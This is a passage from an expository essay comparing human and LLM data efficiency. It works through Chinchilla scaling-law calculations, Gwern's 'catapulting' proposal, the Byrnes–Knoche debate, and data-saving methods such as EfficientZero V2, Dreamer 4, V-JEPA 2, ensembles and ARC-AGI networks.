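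A few experiments avoid the problem by giving an animal and a network the same experience. In one, researchers raised newborn chicks in virtual reality and compared their visual abilities with those of a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs. The essayist Gwern Branwen cites this work in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), along with games of chess and Go and attempts to learn a language from a single book. He says that in such matched comparisons networks learn from little data roughly as well as brains do, and he finds it puzzling that they then need trillions of tokens in pretraining. But these skills are narrow, and the BabyLM models, which also get about as much data as a child does, still trail children in several respects.

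### Choosing what to learn from

People also choose much of their own experience. Someone trying to find a secret number between one and a million, told after each guess whether it is too high or too low, can halve the range every time and finish in about twenty guesses. If the guesses are random, it takes on the order of a million, because the guesser has to wait until they happen to land right next to the secret number. During pretraining, an LLM takes whatever text comes next, whereas a child can ask a question and an adult who gets something wrong can look up that point. One reader of Knoche's essay expects large gains as developers train models more on the models' own attempts and mistakes.

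Gwern accepts that choice could in theory explain the entire gap, but he doesn't believe that children choose well. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game more or less at random, and he thinks an adult would learn the game faster by exploring more thoughtfully. These are casual observations, and a child may get more from the hundredth viewing than it seems. Nobody in this exchange offers a measurement of how much data children save by choosing.

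Marblestone suggests that evolution's main contribution was built-in rewards, such as curiosity, pain and the wish for approval, which direct what a person learns. Knoche finds the best support for this in computer games where points are rare. An agent rewarded only for points may wander for a long time without learning anything, whereas one also rewarded for reaching new places keeps exploring. DeepMind's Agent57 used rewards of this kind to beat a standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari test. It needed nearly 80 billion frames of play, or about 40 years at normal speed, so curiosity made the hard games learnable but the agent still learned slowly. Byrnes, who studies how reward functions affect safety, also seems to doubt that they explain much of the gap.

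### What a bigger network would save

The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel compares 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters for a frontier model, a ratio of 20. Knoche compares 150 trillion with a rumoured 10 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a ratio of 15. Both treat one synapse as one parameter, which could be badly wrong. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical nerve cell in detail, so a synapse might be worth many parameters. Byrnes replies that much of this detail may do nothing useful, just as engineers describe a real transistor with a 22-parameter model even though it works as a switch in a computer.

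Larger networks do learn more from each token. The Chinchilla scaling law makes it possible to calculate how much data the extra size would save. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

- *L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token.
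- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable.
- *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra error from having a network of limited size.
- *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra error from having seen a limited amount of text.
- *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the experiments. The exponents *a* and *b* determine how quickly each error shrinks.

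An infinitely large network would have no size error, but its data error would stay the same. Developers could then train it on less text, letting the data error grow by the amount of size error removed, and the total error would be unchanged. The amount of text saved depends on how large the size error was to begin with.

Consider a model that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Training costs about 6*ND* operations, so 1 percent more parameters means about 1 percent fewer tokens. The larger size lowers the loss by 0.01 × *a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ, and the smaller amount of text raises it by 0.01 × *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ. At the best balance the two cancel out, a condition that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also derives, using calculus:

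*a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ = *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ

The size error is therefore *b*/*a* times the data error, and the two together come to (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*ᵇ. An infinitely large network with the same loss needs only *D*′ tokens, where

*B*/*D*′ᵇ = (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*ᵇ, which gives *D*/*D*′ = (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*)

The original constants contain an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph in the paper and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) made a separate fit with the two exponents set equal. The saving hardly depends on which constants one uses:

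| Fit | *a* | *b* | Data saved by infinite size | Data saved by 20 times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times | 4.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times | 4.2 times |

So Patel's rounded figure of ten is slightly too high. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, cutting the data by a factor of 100,000 would multiply the data error by 67, and removing the size error would offset only a doubling. An infinitely large network that read an adult's 200 million tokens once would predict text about as well as a network of 54 million parameters, roughly the size of the BabyLM baselines, trained on 1.4 billion tokens. If the formula holds at brain-like proportions, a bigger network of the current kind would close very little of the gap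 in word count.

### How far the formula reaches

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and assumed that no model trained on the same text twice. A brain with 150 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens of language would have 750,000 synapses per token. The closest runs in the Chinchilla data have only a few parameters per token, and the formula already fits those badly. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with more than 2.5 parameters per token because their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of models with similar computing budgets. They could not explain the higher losses. If anything, the misfit counts against the size explanation, since the oversized networks did worse than expected.

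The formula also treats size and data as separate, as though more parameters helped equally however much text there is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two large sets of training runs and found it false. The Chinchilla formula errs most where a model is very large for its data or very small. They improved the predictions by raising the two errors to a joint power *k*:

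*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ)ᵏ

Patel's argument still holds after this correction. The best balance of size and data meets the same condition as before, and the power *k* cancels when comparing two models with the same loss, so the saving is still (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*), with newly fitted exponents. The researchers also found that increasing size and data together helps more than their separate effects would imply, which again suggests that increasing size without adding data achieves less than the simple formula predicts.

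Still, both formulas come from ordinary models, and the brain lies far outside the range of anything researchers have trained. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Chinchilla's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the computing budgets used for the fit. At the budgets of frontier models, the best ratios of tokens to parameters under the Chinchilla and Skaling formulas differ by a factor of a hundred. So the factor of seven is a good estimate for moderate increases in size, but a guess for a network of brain-like proportions. The formula also can't cover a learner that goes over its memories many times, or one with a different training method. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", which fits the numbers, but different data or training could produce a different curve, as could a new algorithm.

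Gwern also mentions that children who lose half of their brain to surgery early in life can develop surprisingly well, and that ravens and parrots do clever things with very small brains. The children's development suggests that data efficiency doesn't depend on having as many synapses as possible. The formula is consistent with that, because in a network that is already enormous for its data, the size error is close to zero, and halving the network barely changes it. If brains work at all like this, they passed the point where extra size helps long ago.

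### Why developers did not save text

The factor of seven applies to a model that uses its training budget in the best way, and many models don't. A developer also has to pay each time someone uses the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore train many models on far more text than the Chinchilla balance of about 20 tokens per parameter. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. With the corrected constants, its loss equals that of:

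- a 34-billion-parameter model trained on about 650 billion tokens, 23 times less text and about a fifth of the training computation
- an infinitely large model trained on about 90 billion tokens, roughly 170 times less text

Most of the trillions of tokens used to train a model like this serve to keep it small, so the total is a poor guide to how much text the method needs. Making the largest models even larger would save less data. A model with 405 billion parameters, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, is much closer to the best balance of size and data, and even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed to match it only about elevenfold.

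These savings are still too small to close the gap in words, because the infinitely large network needs 90 billion tokens, about 450 times an adult's 200 million. They would close the gap in sensory tokens, since a person who takes in 110 billion tokens through the eyes by the age of eighteen has had more than the network needs. This is the best quantitative case for Knoche's view, but it assumes that a token of sight teaches as much as a token of text, and the abilities of people blind from birth make that doubtful.

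A lifetime limits how much a person can see and hear, while evolution could add synapses as long as people ate more to fuel them. LLM developers had the opposite problem, with more text on the internet than they had the computation to process. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that they could get better results from the same computation by training a smaller model on more text. Their 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, clearly beat Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens with the same amount of computation. After that, a company that economised on text would have got a worse model for its money. This incentive explains why the industry did little to improve data efficiency, and it makes it more likely that easy improvements exist. It isn't evidence that those improvements would be large enough to match people.

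### Gwern's oversized networks

Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a way for size to matter far more than the scaling law allows. He suggests, in an idea he first recorded in April 2024, that brains are extremely oversized networks that learn through large, disruptive corrections. The learning rate sets the size of each correction to a network's weights. LLM developers keep it fairly low, so that a model settles into the nearest set of weights that predicts its text well. Gwern thinks this gives the model a huge collection of memorised facts and shortcuts, which work on familiar material but fail on unusual problems. High learning rates would keep "catapulting" the network out of such solutions until it finds a more general one.

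Gwern's main evidence is a laboratory effect called grokking. Researchers trained a small network on an arithmetic task until it had memorised every training example but still failed on new ones. When they kept training it long after it seemed to have nothing left to learn, it sometimes began to solve new ones too, because it had replaced its memorised answers with a general procedure. Pressure to keep the weights small makes this more likely, because memorising takes large, precise weights. Gwern argues that an oversized network has more paths from memorised answers to a general procedure. Existing LLM training never gets that far, since it would take an impossible number of passes over so much text.

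The proposal would also explain why people remember so little. An LLM can recite a page after training on it once, while most people forget nearly everything they read, along with their early childhood. If each correction is large, it overwrites details and leaves mainly what many experiences have in common. Gwern thinks the same process produces the spurts and phases of odd mistakes in childhood development. He also thinks savants, who may memorise whole books yet struggle with a proverb, show what happens when a brain memorises at the expense of generalising. But he chose most of this evidence because it fits, so a theory meant to explain forgetting, sleep, savants and childhood also needs to make a prediction that could fail.

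The full experiment he proposes would train a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million carefully chosen words, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. By the usual rule of thumb, one pass over those words with 100 trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10²² operations, a ninth of the number used to train the 8-billion-parameter model above. Holding such a network in memory would be hard, and he expects training to take many steps that computers can't run in parallel. He also suggests a test that needs less computation, which is to check whether catapulted networks improve faster than ordinary ones on the hardest 0.1 percent of arithmetic problems, even if they start out worse. Another test uses small image classifiers, which should become much harder to fool with tiny changes to a picture.

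Gwern reports no results from any of these tests. He says there is essentially no research on LLMs above 10 trillion parameters, or on rising and falling learning rates in large LLMs, though researchers have studied both grokking and such learning rates in small networks. For now, the proposal is a reason to doubt that the factor of seven holds at brain-like proportions. Its success would only partly support the view that nothing new is needed, because the proposal keeps today's networks but requires a training recipe that nobody has yet made work. Gwern expects that recipe to save both computation and data, which is close to what Byrnes fears.

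### Byrnes's replies

Byrnes answers Knoche with his point that no known algorithm could learn to drive from thirty hours of lessons, even after eighteen years of general experience. He anticipates two excuses, that the resulting network would be too big for a car's computer or that training it would cost too much. He rejects both but doesn't give his reasons there.

Knoche defends the first excuse. Tesla's current in-car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters stored at four bits each, whereas the driver's brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. If driving follows a law like Chinchilla's, the network's small size causes some error that no number of miles can remove, and fully solving driving might take a bigger computer. He notes that the comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because an image network can apply one set of weights across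 the whole picture, while the brain needs separate synapses for each part. Nobody has shown that driving follows such a law. One test is whether a much larger driving network, run in a data centre, learns from far fewer miles, as the idea predicts.

But Knoche concedes that researchers still lack "a few algorithmic ideas" for teaching a machine to drive the way people learn to, especially for training a world model that generalizes to new situations. He expects these ideas to look much like existing ones and to need more computation, though he adds that he may lack the imagination to see alternatives. The two men therefore agree that something is missing from current methods, but disagree about how unfamiliar it will be and how much computation it will need.

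Byrnes also objects to treating the brain as a very large LLM. On that view, an LLM with 100 trillion parameters might be both more capable and more data-efficient, which would explain why people still have the advantage. He grants that this story "hangs together" but rejects it because brains differ from LLMs in kind. Brains keep learning throughout life, plan with a model of the world, and don't learn by imitation in the strict sense that LLMs do, and the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like transformer layers. These differences make it risky to apply a formula for LLMs to people, but they don't establish which difference makes people more data-efficient. Knoche already counts two of them, planning with a world model and continual learning, among the missing pieces that he thinks researchers roughly know how to build.

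Knoche doubts that the brain's advantage lies in how it adjusts its connections. Training programs use backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to an error, and the brain almost certainly does something else. Neuroscientists have proposed many substitutes that living cells could carry out. According to Knoche and Gwern, none clearly beats backpropagation on a computer. This is evidence against the proposed substitutes, but weaker evidence against the brain's actual learning rule, which nobody knows.

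Even a complete explanation of the data gap would leave much of Byrnes's position intact. He told Knoche that data efficiency is not his main reason for expecting superintelligence to need little computation. He relies more on estimates of how much calculation the brain does.

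## Methods that already learn from less data, and what they cost

Researchers have already used video games, robots, text and visual puzzles to test several methods of the kind that Knoche expects to close much of the gap. For most of these methods, we can roughly estimate how much data they save and how much computation they use to do it.

### Learning a game in two hours

An agent that learns purely by trial and error has to make a move in the real game to find out where it leads. In model-based RL, the agent also learns to predict the consequences of its moves, so it can practise on its own predictions and needs less real play. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, built an agent of this kind, a distant descendant of AlphaZero. On Atari games it works as follows:

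1. A network condenses the current screen into a list of numbers, the state.
2. A second network takes a state and a possible move, and predicts the next state and the points scored.
3. Two more networks suggest promising moves and estimate how many points will follow from a given state.
4. Before each move, the agent picks up to eight candidates and spends 16 imagined steps exploring where they lead, mostly on the candidates that look best.
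5. The agent makes the best move, stores what happened, and trains all the networks on its stored experience.

Much of the agent's stored experience dates from when it played badly, so it searches old positions again with its current networks. This gives it better moves to imitate and a better estimate of each position's value. The re-analysis helps only if the learned model is accurate, so early in training the agent relies more on the points it actually scored.

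The usual test of fast learning, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 moves in each of 26 games. Each move lasts four frames, so the agent gets just under two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, EfficientZero V2 has a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. Agent57 used nearly 80 billion frames per game, about 200,000 times as much play, but it beat the human score in every game.

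A few very high scores raise the mean. In Breakout, EfficientZero V2 scores almost 14 times the human score on this scale. Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix, Krull and Boxing account for about two thirds of the total score, and the other 21 games average about 1.1. The agent beats the human score in only 15 of the 26 games.

The agent does worst when points are rare or require a long series of correct moves. In Freeway, where a chicken earns a point only after crossing a busy road, it scored nothing. In Private Eye, where a detective has to find clues scattered over many screens, it scored about 100 points, while the human scored nearly 70,000. It also did badly in Seaquest, a submarine game, and in maze games such as Ms. Pac-Man and Alien. Knoche blames missing prior knowledge, since a person knows at once that a chicken at the roadside should probably cross. That fits the experiments in which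 people slowed down when familiar clues were removed, but better exploration might also help.

An agent can also reach such scores without planning in a learned model. For example, BBF has a mean of 2.25 on the same test, though its median is only 0.92. It uses a larger network and trains on its stored experience more often.

We can use the settings that Wang and colleagues list to estimate how much imagined play the agent needs for its two hours of real play. For every real move, the agent trains on 256 stored positions and searches each of them again with 16 imagined steps. That makes 256 × 16 = 4,096 imagined steps per real one, or about ten months of imagined play at normal speed. Byrnes would count those ten months, as he counts self-play, but only the two hours of real play matter to an engineer whose robot breaks when it falls over.

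The amount of computation per real move also depends on how good the search is. On simulated robots that sense their own joint positions, EfficientZero V2 is about as data-efficient as TD-MPC2, a rival agent (their average scores are 723 and 741), but it predicts only 32 states to choose a move, while TD-MPC2 predicts 9,216. The gap between EfficientZero V2 and other agents narrows when all of them get more data, which suggests that its advantage is mostly in how quickly it learns rather than how well it eventually performs.

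### Minecraft from recordings

Collecting a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player has to gather wood, make increasingly better tools, and dig deep underground, in a newly generated world each time. *DreamerV3*, the agent from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first to learn to do this from scratch, without human examples. It practised inside a learned world model but also needed up to 100 million steps of live play, or about 1,400 hours at 20 steps per second.

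Its successor, Dreamer 4, trained without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) used 2,541 hours of recordings by paid players. A network first learned from these recordings to predict how the game's picture changes in response to mouse movements and key presses. The same network then learned to imitate the players on 20 subtasks, such as cutting down a tree, and to predict when a player had completed one. Finally, the agent practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with predicted success as its reward.

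In a thousand one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90 percent of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29 percent of the time, and found a diamond 0.7 percent of the time. An earlier OpenAI agent that learned by imitation from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos usually got no further than making sticks. A version of Google's Gemma 3, which had already learned from a great deal of text and images, made an iron pickaxe 11 percent of the time after training on the relevant recordings. Practice in the world model improved Dreamer 4's results over imitation alone, most of all on the hardest steps.

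The agent needed help with the overall plan, though. The researchers labelled the subtasks and, during the test, gave the agent a fixed sequence of instructions for moving from one to the next. The world model also remembers only the last 9.6 seconds. A person playing inside it completed 14 of 16 short tasks, including building a wall and riding a boat, but the objects the player carried sometimes became unclear or changed. Finding a diamond seven times in a thousand after about 2,500 hours of examples falls far short of human learning, even that of a player who starts out knowing nothing about the game.

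Another result from the same experiments may matter more for data efficiency. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 hours. It got 85 percent of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of how well it predicted their effects, and 100 percent on another. In a second test, they gave it actions only for the game's ordinary landscapes. It still got about 80 percent of the benefit in two very different-looking regions, where its training data was video without recorded actions. An agent could therefore learn most of how a world works by watching, and then need only a little practice to connect what it has seen with its own movements. People probably do something similar when they watch others drive for years before their first lesson.

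Imagined play takes a lot of computation here. Hafner and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips. To predict one frame, the model runs each of 256 tokens through a network of 1.6 billion parameters four times. Using the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token, one second of imagined play takes about 65 trillion operations, far more than running the game itself. Imagined play makes sense for robots, where real practice is slow and can be dangerous, but not for a game that a computer can run thousands of times in parallel.

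### Predicting states instead of pixels

Dreamer 4 predicts a compressed version of each frame that it can turn back into the full picture, so it has to track many details that are irrelevant to the task. LeCun argues that much of any scene, such as the movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable and unimportant, and that a learner shouldn't try to predict it. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the visible part of a video into an abstract description, and a second network predicts the description of a hidden part. A slowly changing copy of the first network supplies the correct description. Without this or a similar precaution, the system could predict perfectly by giving every scene the same description.

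EfficientZero V2 similarly compares its predicted state with the state it computes from the next real screen, without redrawing the screen. JEPA applies this kind of prediction to all sorts of video, before the system is given a task.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta tried it on robots in *V-JEPA 2*, published in June 2025. They first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video. They then added a network that predicts how the abstract description changes when a robot arm moves, and trained it on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To give the robot a task, they showed it a picture of the desired result. The system predicted the outcomes of possible movements and chose the movements whose predicted outcome came closest to the picture.

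The researchers tested this in two laboratories whose robot arms had contributed no training data. The arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds. The system was sensitive to the camera's position, and for longer tasks people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps.

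Sixty-two hours is not much more than a teenager's driving practice, and *V-JEPA 2* resembles the learner that Byrnes says nobody can build, which watches the world for years and then learns a physical skill from a few dozen hours of experience. But moving a cup to a place shown in a picture is much easier than driving through a city, and the model also needed about eleven times as many hours of video as a sixteen-year-old has been awake. JEPA therefore needs little data for the last stage of learning, the physical skill, but nobody has yet shown that it can manage with little for the first stage, learning from video.

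### Language from a fixed amount of text

The simplest way to get more out of a text is to train on it again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes over a text are almost as good as training on the same amount of new text, but the benefit of further passes falls off quickly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) still uses this result as the starting point for its experiments. Four passes over one text take the same amount of computation as one pass over a text four times as long, so repetition reduces the data needed with little loss in performance and no extra computation.

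Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's figure for the language an adult has taken in. When they trained an ordinary model for too many passes over the text, or made it too large, it memorised the text and got worse at predicting new text.

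They prevented this with weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero and makes memorising harder. The best setting for large models was about 30 times stronger than usual. With it, larger models kept improving, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the standard recipe would have done with 2.09 times as much text. The researchers estimated from the trend that an infinitely large model would raise this figure to 2.29. This agrees with the Chinchilla formula, which suggests that increasing a model's size helps but soon stops making much difference.

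Kim and colleagues got further by training several networks separately, from different random starting points, and averaging their predictions, a method called an ensemble. This may help because a text often contains several clues to the same answer, and a single network tends to rely on one of them, while separately trained networks pick up different ones. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. According to the fitted curves, infinitely many infinitely large models would reduce it by a factor of 5.17, the figure in the paper's abstract. They tested the approach with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their curves suggest that the saving would stay about the same with more.

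Going by their settings, the five models each go over the text about 16 times, so training the ensemble takes about 80 times as much arithmetic as training one such model for a single pass. Using the ensemble also takes more computation, since all five networks have to run for every prediction. The researchers showed that this extra computation during use is avoidable. They had an ensemble of eight networks write new text, then trained a single small network on a mixture of that and the original text. The small network kept 83 percent of the benefit.

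In the same paper, Kim and colleagues report a larger reduction in data, of 17.5 times. They continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text, and eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens did slightly better on average than one trained on 73 billion. But the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original settings, which were poor. Reducing the number of tokens processed before each update, with no other change, raised the average score after 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. The reduction in data would probably be smaller if the model trained on 73 billion tokens had the same improvement.

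### The Slowrun competition

*NanoGPT Slowrun* is an open competition on this question. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on time or computation, and the model that best predicts unseen text wins. The training text has about three quarters as many words as the BabyLM organisers estimate a child has encountered by age twelve or thirteen. But the entries can be far larger than the BabyLM models and can go over the text hundreds of times.

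The best fully described result comes from Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*. Their model has 1.8 billion parameters, or 18 for every token of training text. They repeatedly raise the learning rate, which moves the network away from the solution it has settled into, then lower it again and save a copy. After the first few copies, each new one learns from the previous copy's predictions as well as from the text. Finally, a short fitting procedure on text held back from training sets how much weight each copy gets in the combined prediction.

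| Method | Real text | Saving in data | Passes over the text, all models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1.4-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 2.1 times | 8 |
| Five such models, averaged (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times | 80 |
| Eight 1.8-billion-parameter models, averaged (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | 10 times | 256 |
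| *q0* (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | 12 times | 256 |
| *q0* with more training (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | 12.9 times | 960 |

The savings in the upper two rows look small next to the others partly because Kim and colleagues used a well-tuned baseline that already repeats its training text, whereas Slowrun's baseline is nanochat, a simple public recipe.

Suppose the 1.8-billion-parameter model could reach the last row's result with a single pass over 12.9 times as much new text. It would then need the computation of 12.9 passes instead of 960, so saving the data takes about 74 times as much computation. The returns also fall steeply, as almost four times as much training raises the saving only from 12 to 12.9 times. A better method can achieve a given saving with less training, because *q0* matches the eight averaged models after about 67 passes instead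 of 256, with the same number of models in the final prediction.

Gwern proposes that oversized networks with rising and falling learning rates might learn as people do. Mandal and colleagues use both, and both seem to help. But the gain over separately trained networks is modest, and it comes partly from combining many copies, whereas Gwern expects a single network to find a more general solution. The model is also thousands of times smaller than he thinks necessary, so this is only a weak test of his proposal.

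*q0* saves somewhat more data when it is measured on answering questions instead of predicting text, about 16 times on average over three tests. But the scores are still low. After 960 passes, the combined models answer 49 percent of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Guessing would get about 25 percent. So even with a large amount of extra computation, training on about as many words as a child encounters has not produced a model that knows as much as a child.

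### Making new text, and training on patterns first

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining gets more from a text by using its connections to other documents. Knoche describes how Yang and colleagues (2025) searched a training set for pairs of documents on similar subjects and trained a model to write the second document of a pair after reading the first. To do this well, the model has to infer the underlying subject of the first document. They then used the model to write new documents based on the whole collection and added these to the training data.

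Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, did better with these extra documents than with repeated text. They gained up to 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given. Because the benefit of more text falls off as the amount grows, a model would need less than 60 percent of that extra text to improve as much. This is the largest-scale evidence among these language experiments. The comparison held the number of training tokens equal but didn't count the work of finding the pairs and training the model that wrote the documents. The search for pairs also relied on an outside model.

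Pre-pretraining uses material with no human content. Lee and colleagues (2026), again in Knoche's account, used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change at each step according to a simple local rule. Every training sequence followed a different rule, so the network had to work out the rule from the sequence to predict how the grid would change. The researchers left out sequences that were too regular or too chaotic. After training on about 160 million tokens of these sequences, the network went on to ordinary text, mathematics or code.

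The network then learned up to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from random weights, and its final uncertainty about the next token was up to 6 percent lower. It also did better than a network whose first stage used ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. The network had apparently learned something general from the grids about finding patterns and following them over long stretches.

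This is the clearest case of a method that saves both data and computation, but the effect is small and may depend on how researchers measure it. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* points out that earlier work on the technique did not explicitly compare results at equal computation across situations where text is scarce, where it is plentiful, and where developers train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla balance. Training a network on the grids first takes extra computation, and when text is plentiful, that computation might have gone into training on more of it.

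### Small networks on ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI puzzles seem well suited to testing data efficiency. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In 2025, several groups trained tiny networks on these puzzles from scratch, with no language.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading LLM. It has two linked parts, one slow and one fast, based on a theory of how the brain organises thought. It learned from about a thousand puzzles and solved 40 percent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The result drew wide attention as evidence that a brain-like design could replace enormous amounts of data.

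ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, then tested the model and its components. The model scored 32 percent on puzzles ARC Prize had kept from the public, which is still impressive for such a small network. But when an ordinary transformer of the same size replaced the two-part design, it did nearly as well. Most of the gain came from a loop in which the network improves its own answer over several rounds, especially during training. Another large part came from making hundreds of variants of each puzzle by rotating the grids and swapping the colours.

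The network also trained on the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not on the answers it was tested on. When ARC Prize trained it on those pairs alone, it still solved 31 percent of the puzzles, compared with 41 percent in the normal version. So it had learned rather little from other puzzles that carried over to new ones. It mostly learned each test puzzle separately, and this took a long training run, while a person would need a minute or two of thought.

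Later networks did better with simpler designs. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model is a single network with only 7 million parameters that repeatedly improves its answer. It solved 45 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent in the harder ARC-AGI-2, after about three days of training on four powerful chips. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, by Hu and colleagues, treats each puzzle as an image to transform, and its network trains briefly on each new puzzle's examples before answering. A single network with 18 million parameters solved 54.5 percent of ARC-AGI-1, and a combination of several solved 60.4 percent, close to an average person's score.

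These networks do learn from little data, but their designers supplied much of the knowledge they needed. Training on recoloured and rotated copies of a puzzle teaches a network something a person already suspects, that the rule usually doesn't depend on particular colours or directions. Designers who use a network built for images similarly build in the assumption that neighbouring cells are related. One reader of Knoche's essay cites *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* as evidence that human expectations help even with abstract puzzles. And if a thousand puzzles are turned into hundreds of thousands of training examples, the network is again processing each piece of real data many times.

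### How far the savings multiply

Savings from different methods multiply fully only if each method removes a different kind of waste. Five independent savings of ten times each would come to 100,000, enough to cover the whole gap. Kim and colleagues' ensembles roughly doubled the saving they could get from a single model of unlimited size, so ensembling and increasing model size combine well. But the Slowrun results already use most of the same methods, including repetition, an oversized network and averaging, so multiplying the two savings together would count those methods twice.

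Even an infinitely large network would need 90 billion tokens to match an 8-billion-parameter model, which is 450 times as much language as an adult has encountered. If the entire 12.9-fold Slowrun saving came on top, the network would still need about 35 times as much as an adult. The true gap is probably larger, because this estimate counts the benefit of size twice and assumes that a result from 100 million tokens holds at 90 billion. On the other hand, the comparison is harsher than it should be, because the target model knows far more facts than any one adult. Synthetic documents or pre-pretraining might reduce the gap further, but nobody has measured how much they add to a model that already has the other improvements.

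RL agents have cut their data use far more than language models have, from 80 billion frames to 400,000. This is partly because the earlier agents were so wasteful, and partly because a game has fixed rules, so an agent can get endless useful practice in a learned model of it. No such model exists for most of what people do at work. Knoche says that nobody has yet demonstrated a world model general enough to cover the range of subjects LLMs handle. An agent that has to negotiate a contract, for example, can't usefully rehearse the negotiation thousands of times unless its model of the other side is realistic.

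One of Knoche's readers doubts that LLMs need a learned world model for the tasks on which companies now train them. A coding agent can run its program, which takes less computation than predicting what the program would do and is always accurate. The same reader thinks that the ability to plan in steps of different lengths is more important, and that current methods lack it. A person planning a trip thinks about booking a flight and getting to the airport, not about every finger movement on the keyboard. EfficientZero V2 simulates one short move after another, and researchers gave Dreamer 4 the larger steps. An agent that formed such steps by itself might do better at games like Private Eye, and would need fewer simulated moves to look equally far ahead.

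So far, most large savings in data have required much more computation per piece of real data, such as thousands of imagined steps for each move in an Atari game or hundreds of passes over the same text. Knoche expects this to become more common as researchers use up the easy improvements. But some improvements have reduced the computation needed. For example, *q0* needed about a quarter as many passes as the method before it. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run human-level AI, which would require a method that saves enormous amounts of both data and computation. The closest to such a method in these experiments is training on cellular automata, which made learning at most 1.6 times as fast.

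## What the human cortex proves

Byrnes expects researchers to find a method that saves both data and computation because the human brain is a working example of one. In *Foom & Doom 1* he calls the cortex an existence proof. The argument has five premises:

- The cortex is roughly one learning algorithm, repeated.
- It starts out largely untrained and learns what it knows during life.
- The whole brain's design fits into a small genome.
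- Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees.
- That one design produced farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared it for.

From these premises he infers his "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

### One algorithm, repeated

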